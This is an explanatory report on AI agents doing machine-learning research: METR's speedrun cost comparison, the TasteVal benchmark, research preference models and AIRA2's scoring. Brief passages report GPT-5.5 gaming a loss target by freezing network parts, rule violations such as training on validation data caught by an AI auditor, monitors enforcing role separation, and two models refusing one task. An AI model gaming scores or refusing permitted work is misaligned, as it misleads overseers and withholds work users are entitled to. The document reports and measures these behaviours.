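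Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, have a simple model of what would follow if agents could find only some kinds of improvement. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent can reach only a share *λ* but picks those faster. If *H* and *A* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which they find apples, the share left on the tree is

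*λ* × e^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*hH*)

Suppose that a person working alone would find 63% of all improvements for $10,000. Suppose also that an agent can find 30% of all improvements, and finds those at ten times the person's rate per dollar.

| Spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,430 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

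The agent finds more improvements than people at first, then runs out of ones it can find. A second run adds almost nothing, whereas people given a second $10,000 still find much of what remains. With these numbers, the best plan is to stop the agent after about $1,350, when it has found 22% of the improvements, and spend the rest of the budget on people. Each new agent therefore gives a one-time jump in progress, and the next jump requires an agent that can find improvements the previous one could not.

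The model leaves out two things that would make agents more valuable: people can work with them, and new human ideas create new settings for them to tune. Cunningham and Shetty also expect agents to do better at improving prompts or the software around a model than at pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), where testing an idea at scale is slow and expensive.

### What agents cost compared with experts

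METR (2026) defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person make the same progress on a problem, which is where the two curves cross. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person makes more on larger ones.

To estimate how much human work an improvement takes, METR asked two leading speedrun contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster. METR combined their answers with estimates from a language model given the code of every record, and arrived at about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so experts also search by trial and error.

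METR then let agents work from the 78th record, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days, with 32 GPUs always available. It re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared on re-testing, as expected from the calculation about lucky trials. Of the best two models, Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, while GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

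The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of these two models' changes good enough to accept, but those changes accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only the acceptable changes, the gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%, which people would deliver for roughly $2,250 and $1,250 at METR's rate. The maintainer especially liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the GPUs, which the model found by examining the timing of training steps. But GPT-5.5 also produced about 650 variants, most of which were new combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer thought changes of that kind were less useful for other models.

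Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The human contributors usually worked on a single GPU and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records combined. One of them said ideas had been the bottleneck, not compute. The agents made up for weaker ideas by running more experiments, which gained little for the money on a problem that people had already optimised for two years.

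These figures are rough. METR left the contributors' computing costs out of the human rate, which slightly understates what their work cost, and it probably missed much of the time they spent thinking. Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 if a 1% improvement costs $10,000 of human work, and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000. METR also thought its setup used compute inefficiently, but did not expect a better setup to raise the maximum speedup much.

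METR's test also did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder pointed out, and laboratories have released stronger models since. For other kinds of work, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that running a leading model costs about 3% as much as a human on tasks so long that the model completes half of them. That figure covers the model's own computation, whereas most of the money in the speedrun went on experiments.

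Agents and people may achieve more together than either would alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Every participant had an AI, so the pilot measures the benefit of a better model, not the benefit of having AI rather than none.

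### When cheap trials can replace judgement

The number of trials an agent can run depends on how much compute each one uses. Autoresearch succeeded about once in 35 trials and used less than three GPU-hours per success. At the same success rate, Hugging Face's 12-GPU-day pilots would take 420 GPU-days per success, and full training runs of SmolLM3 would take about 400,000 GPU-days. A laboratory whose trials use a lot of compute has to succeed in a larger share of them, either through better judgement or by having a model rank the candidates before running them.

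Even when each run is fast, testing changes also takes longer as the easy gains run out and the remaining improvements get smaller. Averaging *n* runs reduces random error only by a factor of √*n*, so detecting an improvement one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many runs. METR's agents had to confirm each promising change with eight runs of a task that takes less than two minutes.

An agent can improve even an exact score with changes that are useless elsewhere. Ning and colleagues kept the measuring code out of the agents' reach so that no agent could print a false result, but this does not prevent such changes. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Training finished sooner, but the trick depended on that exact target, and the maintainer would have rejected it after reading the code.

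A method that wins in five-minute runs may also lose in longer ones, because the scaling curves of two methods can cross. Ideas from a small contest can work at very large scale, as Muon did. But speedrun times alone could not show that Muon was the important idea, because adopting FlexAttention, an existing software library, cut the training time by 30%, more than Muon did. Researchers learned Muon's wider value by testing it on other models.

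Karpathy expects progress to be uneven for this reason. Models keep improving at coding and other work that is easy to check, but they do worse at "anything that feels softer". METR's November 2026 results are consistent with this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

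## Experiment design by AI compared with human experts

A research agent that tunes a small model chooses the changes and writes the code, so its score depends on both skills. It can also make up for weak ideas by running more trials. To measure experimental judgement alone, an evaluator has to hand the coding to someone else and give every participant the same experiment compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that P-Zero Research released in October 2026, compares 20 AI models from 2023 to 2026 with 24 human experts in this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and matched the experts with less than half the compute.

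### One participant chooses, another codes

In every run, a Researcher decides what to try and a Coder carries it out. The Researcher is either the model under test or a human expert. After reading the instructions and the training and validation data, the Researcher describes an experiment in plain language. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 GPU and sends back a report. The Researcher can watch the training curves and cancel an experiment at any time, but never sees the code. The Coder may not suggest what to try next or explain results, and does not know whether a person or a model is giving the instructions.

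Two AI monitors enforce this division of labour. One rejects any experiment description that dictates code or leaves research decisions to the Coder. The other rejects any report that contains advice or reveals results on the test data. Those results determine the final score, and the Researcher sees only validation scores.

Each run is limited to 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours overall. Forty GPU-hours is about a seventh of the compute in one standard Hugging Face pilot. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time. GPU time counts only while the GPU is busy, so the Researcher can think for as long as the 120 hours allow.

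Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, spending about 30 hours on each. These include choosing training data, pretraining and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts (inputs written to provoke bad behaviour). Each task is meant to allow scores far above what an expert could reach in 40 GPU-hours. The tasks remain secret because published solutions could end up in the training data of later models.

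In one example task, which was left out of the test, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss over the nine languages, weighted equally. The raw text has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu.

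A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. The model trains on the whole Zulu pool more than four times and on less than 4% of the Mandarin. The loss for each language is a baseline for later questions, such as whether a fifth pass through the Zulu text helps more than extra Basque, or which pages to filter out. The Researcher has to choose which of these questions to answer, because forty hours isn't enough for all of them.

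The experts had done research closely related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the literature before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, with an average of three. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt on each task as the expert baseline but averaged each model's results over six runs per task, so the models were compared with a higher standard than a typical expert's performance.

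### How the compute multiplier works

A model's compute multiplier is the number of GPU-hours the expert baseline needs to reach a score, divided by the number the model needs. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes lower after 40 GPU-hours and the model passed that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes lower after 40 GPU-hours and the expert passed that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed less than 3 of their 40 GPU-hours to match its final score.

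The overall result is a geometric mean, taken first over the runs on each task and then over the tasks. With this method, multipliers of 4 and 1/4 cancel out and average 1. An ordinary mean would give about 2.1 and make the model look twice as good as the expert.

A direct comparison with the experts works badly for models far above or below human level. Two models that pass the experts' best score after 20 hours would each get a multiplier of 2, even if one went on to a much better result. The calculation also cannot distinguish between models that finish below the expert's first submission. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points. They compare each model with the reference nearest to it in release date, then convert the result into a comparison with the experts.

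Suppose a new model needs half the compute of the Opus 5.0 reference, and this reference is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts. The new model's multiplier is then 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. The conversion adds uncertainty, since the ratio between two references varied by up to a factor of nine across tasks. It also affects the headline figure, because the nearest reference for Opus 5.5 is Opus 5.0.

A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same GPU. This differs from reaching it in the same time with half as many GPUs, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from earlier results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

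### Results and costs

The last column below shows final scores after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
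| Experts (best attempt per task) | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Four models have a multiplier above 1, but only the interval for Opus 5.5 lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. But an unusually hard or easy task shifts all the models' multipliers together, so the trend over time is more certain than any single multiplier. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the tasks. Scoring everyone on the other seven changes their multipliers only slightly, to 2.25 and 1.68.

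Cheating does not explain why four models beat the experts. An AI auditor checked every run for scores obtained by breaking the rules, and it flagged none of those models' official submissions. People confirmed each violation before disqualifying a submission. The most common violation was training on the validation data.

An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run. Both figures include about $100 of GPU time for a full run, at $2.50 an hour, so nearly all the saving is on labour. A laboratory could buy 32 Opus 5.5 runs for the price of one expert run, but they would use 1,280 GPU-hours instead of 40. If the laboratory's GPUs are already busy, the multiplier of 2.3 matters more than the low price.

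On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted progress against cost, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money. The two curves never crossed within the observed budgets, so there was no expenditure horizon like the one METR measured on the NanoGPT speedrun. Besides the newer model, one likely reason for the difference is that people had already spent two years improving the speedrun, while TasteVal's participants began with fresh problems, where known techniques could still bring large gains. It is unclear whether more GPU time would have helped the experts catch up.

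### Why final scores have not accelerated

The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) since GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14.0 months (6.6 to 54). Jaffe and Sherburn located this change by fitting separate trends before and after each possible break and choosing the pair that fit best. When they repeated the analysis on resampled data, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at a nearby release in most of the others. When they varied the method, the typical estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

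The faster trend is still based on a short history of about three doublings, with the multiplier rising from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5.

Final scores show no clear acceleration. Relative to the experts, they have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months. The two trends can differ because a researcher usually makes fast progress at first and slow progress later. An invented expert, whose progress slows in this way, illustrates the effect:

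| Model's final score | Hours the expert took to reach it | Model's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 1.0 |

Doubling the score from 0.35 to 0.70 doubles the multiplier. Raising the score by only 11%, from 0.90 to 1.00, also doubles the multiplier, because the expert needed 20 hours to gain the last 0.10.

Between o1 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose 4-fold and the final score 3.2-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose 8.2-fold but the score only 1.6-fold. Some of the multiplier's acceleration may therefore have come from models approaching the scores at which human experts improve slowly, where an ordinary gain in score counts as a large saving in compute.

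A laboratory that wants to reach a given result still benefits from those savings. But the slower trend is the relevant one for a laboratory that wants to know how much better its results will be after a fixed amount of compute. Forecasts of AI progress usually require the fixed-compute figure, so the choice of measure affects them greatly.

The compute multiplier has also risen faster relative to general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Up to GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled for every 15.7-point gain in ECI, and since then it has doubled for every 4.6 points. Models improving more quickly can't explain that change, but the flattening of the experts' curves might explain part of it.

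Newer models also make better use of a long run. Fable 5.1 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 GPU-hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often got a first solution working and then mostly adjusted its settings.

### More thinking, less feedback

To find out what the multiplier depends on, Jaffe and Sherburn varied how much Opus 5.0 thought before acting. With the same GPU budget, its multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. They then tried a version that had to keep working during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, and the total cost rose by 53%. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra gain could be due to chance.

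With the extra thinking, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. Thinking can therefore partly replace experiments. But it also uses GPU time, which TasteVal doesn't count toward the 40 hours.

Another experiment tested whether separating the Researcher from the Coder holds models back, since a Researcher who cannot see the code might miss something useful in it. When Opus 4.8 did all the work itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the separation neither helped nor hurt much, at least for this model. Working alone, the model carried out about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and the cost of model use fell from $190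 to $101 per run. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation scores.

The scoring rule made a bigger difference. Ordinary research often has no exact measure of success, so people have to build their own. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and its scores from the model and told it only that a hidden score existed.

| Model | Multiplier with visible score | Multiplier with hidden score | Share kept (95% interval) |
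|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Hiding the scores cut both models' multipliers by half or slightly more, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see their validation scores, so the figures understate how well the models would compare with people who couldn't. Both models lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that progress is slower on tasks with hidden scores.

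In almost every run, each model made its own test to stand in for the hidden one. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on held-out training data, and those results often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for the true goal is part of experimental judgement, and the newer model was better at it.

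A researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result need not spend GPU time running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from four tasks. The models were given a description of each experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same run and their scores. To measure error, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the difference between the predicted and actual scores by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If scores had been changing by 0.02 on average, a prediction that was off by 0.01 would have an error of 0.5.

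Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. Because this progress is so slow, better prediction of scores is unlikely to have caused the rapid rise in the compute multiplier.

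### How the experts worked differently

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it didn't know how much variation to expect. Karpathy's overnight agent showed a similar weakness when it kept new random seeds as improvements.

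Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually made a single change at a time. Bundling runs saves the Researcher some work, but it then takes longer to spot a bad idea. Fable 5.1 rarely gave up on an idea while an experiment was running, and mostly cancelled experiments because of bugs.

| Average per run | Experts (best attempt per task) | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
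|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments proposed | 48.8 | 23.6 | 23.9 | 25.3 |
| Experiments the monitor rejected | 5.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Experiments cancelled | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The experts cancelled about one experiment in nine, while GPT-6 Astra cancelled fewer than one in a hundred. The experts also asked far more questions about the Coder's progress, using an AI assistant that could read the Coder's transcript. Every expert used the assistant, and they asked a median of 28 questions per run. The models asked questions in only 69% of their runs, with a median of 4 in those runs.

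These habits suggest that the best models could do better with the abilities they already have. Telling a model to measure noise first or to stop failing experiments early might help, much as a shared list of known bugs helped the AIDE agent. TasteVal did not test such instructions individually, so their effect on the multiplier is unknown.

Models also have a reputation for lacking original ideas. To examine this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings. "Composed" submissions combined published components in an unpublished combination. "Modified" submissions changed the structure of at least one borrowed component, and "invented" submissions contained at least one structural component not found in the literature.

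None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, which included failed and rejected proposals. But more ambitious combinations went with better results. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from better runs were composed. Each model before GPT-5.6 Sol had at most one modified submission out of 30.

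The experts' official submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts invented nothing either. With 24 experts, 8% is about two submissions, so the result is poor evidence that people are more inventive than models. It may reflect the test more than inventiveness, because anyone with 40 GPU-hours and a clear score has good reason to combine methods that already work. The labels also depend on one model's judgement, and that model would miss some inventions if it matched new ideas to old papers too readily.

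Jaffe and Sherburn see the lack of invention as a reason for caution about the trend. Models have improved by getting better at tuning and fairly difficult adaptation. If further gains on these tasks require new ideas, the multiplier may double more slowly.

### From one GPU to a frontier laboratory

All eight tasks are easy to check, because scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and the validation data closely resemble the test data. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their tasks an average of 7.5 on a 16-factor scale of messiness, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set from METR. They assigned the scores themselves, and they acknowledge that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. The hidden-score experiment gives a rough idea of what happens when one of those factors is present.

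The small scale may matter even more. In TasteVal, the final score comes from the same kind of small model that the Researcher experiments on. A model could therefore have a multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal and still choose the wrong method for a large training run.

Frontier laboratories also run many experiments at once. Planning a hundred simultaneous experiments requires different skills from choosing the next one after reading the last result. Jaffe and Sherburn think models' advantage in parallel work is probably growing faster than their advantage in serial work, but they have not measured this.

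The Researcher receives a problem and never has to decide whether it is worth solving, which is a large part of research judgement. In *AI #189* (October 2026), thezvi described AIs as good at "the type of research taste we can measure". That qualification applies to TasteVal, which includes only problems with measurable answers.

Other features of the test may understate the models' ability. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the best instructions and tools for each model, and a newer Coder might have improved the results. They also spent little money on running the models. A small change to how the software reused earlier text cut the Researcher's running cost to about a fifth without affecting performance, and the savings could pay for more thinking or more attempts. Laboratories may not yet train their models specifically to design experiments, so the recent gains could be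 a by-product of general improvement.

The experts also had some handicaps. They had to learn to write descriptions that the monitor would accept, and three-quarters of their rejections were for leaving out necessary detail. Their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU-hours. Rejections used no GPU time, so they probably had little effect on the experts' scores. The ban on AI help is a bigger departure from normal practice, because a laboratory could let its experts use Opus 5.5. TasteVal has no results for experts working with Opus 5.5.

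## Predicting which experiment is worth running

An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it may occupy a GPU for hours or days. Agents therefore propose far more experiments than they can run, and their progress depends partly on which ones they pick. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models are improving only slowly at predicting an experiment's exact score, but choosing between experiments requires only a ranking. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested whether a language model can rank experiments well enough to speed up a research agent. Its research preference model, developed mainly at Meta, compares experiments before they are run and picks the most promising one.

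### One step of the search

Foster and colleagues added the preference model to AIRA-dojo, an agent from *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). AIRA-dojo treats research as a search through a tree of solutions, each a complete program that trains a model and makes predictions for the task. The agent can draft a new program, improve one that works or debug one that doesn't.

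To improve a solution, the agent chooses a parent, the program with the highest validation score so far. Its language model writes 15 modified versions of the parent, each with a plan and code. The preference model compares these candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes 14 comparisons. The agent then runs only the winner and adds it to the tree with its score. Ordinary AIRA-dojo writes one candidate and runs it, which on average gives the same result as picking one of the 15 at random.

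Suppose the parent is a text classifier that is right 82% of the time. One candidate uses a larger pretrained model and another averages the predictions of five small ones. If an earlier solution with the larger model scored 79%, that is a reason for the preference model to rank averaging higher.

One version of the preference model chooses between two candidates by reasoning alone. Its input contains the task, both candidates' plans and programs, and as many earlier solutions with their scores as fit. Its instructions are to choose the candidate with the better long-term prospects and not to penalize bugs that are easy to fix.

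The other version runs pilot experiments on the GPU, then chooses based on the results. Most of these pilots train on part of the data, make fewer passes through it or test on a single split. They have a limit of five minutes, but Foster and colleagues told the model it had 45, because otherwise it stopped early and left time unused. After each pilot, a second call to the same model either proposes the most informative next experiment or ends the process. In full runs, this version used pilots only for drafts and improvements, and chose at random among bug fixes.

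### Scores and time saved

The test used AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks that Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) took from 17 machine learning papers. The tasks include answering questions about a text, predicting the properties of molecules and forecasting time series. The agent receives data and a description but no starting code, and has one Nvidia H200 GPU for 24 hours. Foster and colleagues ran each method ten times on every task. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and compared the candidates, so any gain came from the selection step rather than a stronger model.

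A score of 0 on AIRS-Bench matches the worst solution seen from any agent, and a score of 1 matches the best result published before the benchmark came out. Between the two, the scale is logarithmic:

score = (φ(*s*) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published best) − φ(worst)), where φ(*s*) = −log₁₀|*s* − perfect result|

Each halving of the remaining error therefore adds the same amount to the score. For example, if a task's worst accuracy were 50%, the best published accuracy 95% and the highest possible 100%, an accuracy of 90% would score 0.70.

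The table includes two oracles, which run all 15 candidates at every step. The validation oracle keeps the candidate with the best validation score, and the test oracle keeps the one with the best score on the hidden test data. Only the chosen candidate's running time counts toward the 24 hours, so a real agent could not work this way.

| How the agent chose among candidates | Average score | Same score in the invented task | Hours to reach 0.684 |
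|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 89.6% | 24.0 |
| Reasoning only | 0.711 | 90.3% | 14.9 |
| Pilots, then reasoning | 0.729 | 90.7% | 15.5 |
| Validation oracle | 0.748 | 91.1% | |
| Test oracle | 0.759 | 91.3% | |

The gains are small but probably real. Averaged over tasks, a random run with the reasoning version beats a random run without selection 59.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the pilot version. The lower ends of the 95% intervals are 50.7% and 50.2%, just above chance. The two versions did about equally well by this measure, so the evidence that pilots add anything to reasoning is weaker than it appears from the average scores.

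With reasoning, the agent reached the unguided agent's final score in 14.88 hours instead of 24, a speedup of 1.61. With pilots, it took 15.50 hours, a speedup of 1.55. These savings in time look more impressive than the gains in score because a small gain in score late in a run corresponds to a large saving in time, as with the compute multipliers in TasteVal.

These times exclude the language model's computation, which took 0.66 hours of a 24-hour run of the reasoning version. Including it lowers the final score from 0.711 to 0.708 and, if it is spread evenly over the run, reduces the speedup to about 1.57. This overhead could be considerably larger with a bigger model or one that a laboratory pays for by the token.

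Pilots slow the start because they use the same GPU and 24 hours as the full experiments. Early in a run, many changes improve a weak solution, so time spent choosing carefully is largely wasted. Later, few changes help, and testing a bad one in a full run takes longer than a short pilot. This pattern would fit what Zou and colleagues found about greedy search. The pilot version was still slightly behind the reasoning version after 15 hours, then gained 0.045 in the last eight and a half hours. An agent with half a day should therefore skip the pilots.

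### How much selection could add

The oracles give a rough upper limit on these gains. Perfect selection by validation score would add 0.064 to the unguided agent's average, and perfect selection by test score would add 0.075. Measured by validation score, reasoning achieved 42% of the possible gain and pilots achieved 70%. Even with perfect selection, this agent would score well below the published results, which score 1.

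The ceiling is low partly because the judge can only choose among 15 candidates that all come from the same 27-billion-parameter model working on the same parent. If none of them contains a good idea, the judge can't pick one. A model that proposed better experiments would raise the scores of both the random chooser and the oracles.

The ceiling also applies only to choosing whichever candidate scores best immediately, as the oracles do. A candidate that scores worse now may be easier to improve later, and a judge that could recognise such candidates might beat both oracles. Generating more candidates would raise the ceiling too. In tests on stored results, the oracle and the preference model each beat an average candidate by more when the pool was larger.

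Foster and colleagues also checked whether good choices explained good results. They measured how far the chosen candidate's score exceeded the average of its group, then compared this advantage with the final score of each set of runs. The correlation was 0.55. Sets of runs with better choices at individual steps tended to score higher overall, but most of the variation had other causes.

### Accuracy on pairs of experiments

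Full runs took too much compute to use while developing the method, since testing one version required 200 GPUs for a day. Foster and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 pairs of solutions from earlier runs on 40 other tasks, involving images, video and audio. In each pair, the model had to pick the solution that eventually led to the higher test score, either directly or through later versions, so random guessing would be right half the time.

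| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning only | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning only | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning only | 67.4% |
| Opus 4.8 after reading the arguments of all three | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 with 5 minutes of pilots | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 with 30 minutes of pilots | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 with 4 hours of pilots | 84.0% |

Five minutes of pilot experiments improved GPT-5's choices by about 14 percentage points, while combining the arguments of three leading models improved on the best single model by only 2 points. Most of the benefit of experimenting came in the first few minutes. Pilots on the full dataset predicted results better than pilots on a sample. Pilots that left out the learning-rate schedule or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) were much less reliable, because the finished solutions often depended on these techniques.

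Earlier results also helped when the model only reasoned. It was right 65.1% of the time when its argument cited no earlier scores and 81.2% of the time when it cited five or more, though some of the difference may be because comparisons with more evidence are easier. Arguments that appealed to a model's architecture were right slightly less often than those that did not.

The test may overstate how well pilot runs predict which experiments are worth running. AIRA-dojo spends more time developing solutions that score well early, so those solutions have more chances to lead to a high score later. A method that measures early performance will therefore tend to agree with the resulting labels.

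Accuracy on pairs also overstates how often a tournament finds the best candidate. With 15 candidates, the best one usually has to win four comparisons. If it has a 64.7% chance of winning each, it wins the tournament about 18% of the time. At 78.5%, it wins about 39% of the time, compared with 7% for a random pick. But the agent doesn't need the best candidate at every step, because a better-than-average one still saves time.

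*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two language models could pick the better of two solutions to a machine learning task without running either. The test used 18,438 pairs of solutions to 26 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. The more accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, chose correctly 61.5% of the time. When it had to pick the best of five solutions, its accuracy fell to 31.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Running both solutions in a pair and comparing their validation scores identified the better one 72.2% of the time, so even a completed experiment can point to the wrong method.

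Zheng and colleagues then had an agent propose ten changes at a time and run only the one the model ranked highest. On five tasks, it reached its best performance in a sixth of the time an ordinary agent took. This sixfold speedup is much larger than 1.6, but it comes from few tasks, three of which also appeared in the pairs used to develop the method.

### When validation scores mislead

A preference model chooses only which experiment to run. The agent then relies on the validation score to decide what to build on, and an unreliable score can waste the benefit of a good choice. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a Kaggle medal by 9 to 13 percentage points for AIRA-dojo and a related agent. They attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning the search had adapted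 to peculiarities of the validation data.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the problem to poor measurement. The earlier agents had calculated their own scores and often split the data differently for each solution, so a weak solution could rank first because of a lucky split. Bugs could also put a weak solution first. In one contest, an agent's program stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to use numbers. The function then returned a perfect error of 0.0 for any predictions, and a search that relied on this score would never have replaced that solution as its best.

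AIRA2, the successor to AIRA-dojo, moves scoring from the agent to a separate program. It sets aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final solution, uses the same split throughout, and never shows the agent the correct answers for either part. AIRA2 also runs eight agents in parallel on eight GPUs, lets them build on one another's solutions, and allows each to run small tests and fix errors before submitting.

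Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed these features one at a time and ran each version on 30 Kaggle contests. The table gives the average percentage of human entrants that the agent beat.

| Version | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents cannot test or debug before submitting | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Agents do not share solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
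| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents calculate their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

After 24 hours, unreliable scores had lowered performance as much as removing seven of the eight GPUs. After 72 hours they had lowered it more, because the version with one GPU kept improving while the version with unreliable scores stopped improving. With standard errors of around 4 points, the effect of reliable scoring is clear, but the small effect of testing and debugging is uncertain.

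With consistent scoring, test results kept improving even when the final choice relied on the same data that had guided the search, whereas overfitting would have made them worse. Sharing also mattered, as it had for Ning and colleagues' specialists. After three days, eight agents that each started afresh did little better than one agent on a single GPU that built on its earlier work.

Foster and colleagues adopted AIRA2's scoring method, which is why their two oracles finish only 0.011 apart. Their results therefore show how much selection helps when the scores are fairly reliable. In an agent that still calculates its own scores, a preference model would base its predictions on false results and could lose part of its benefit.

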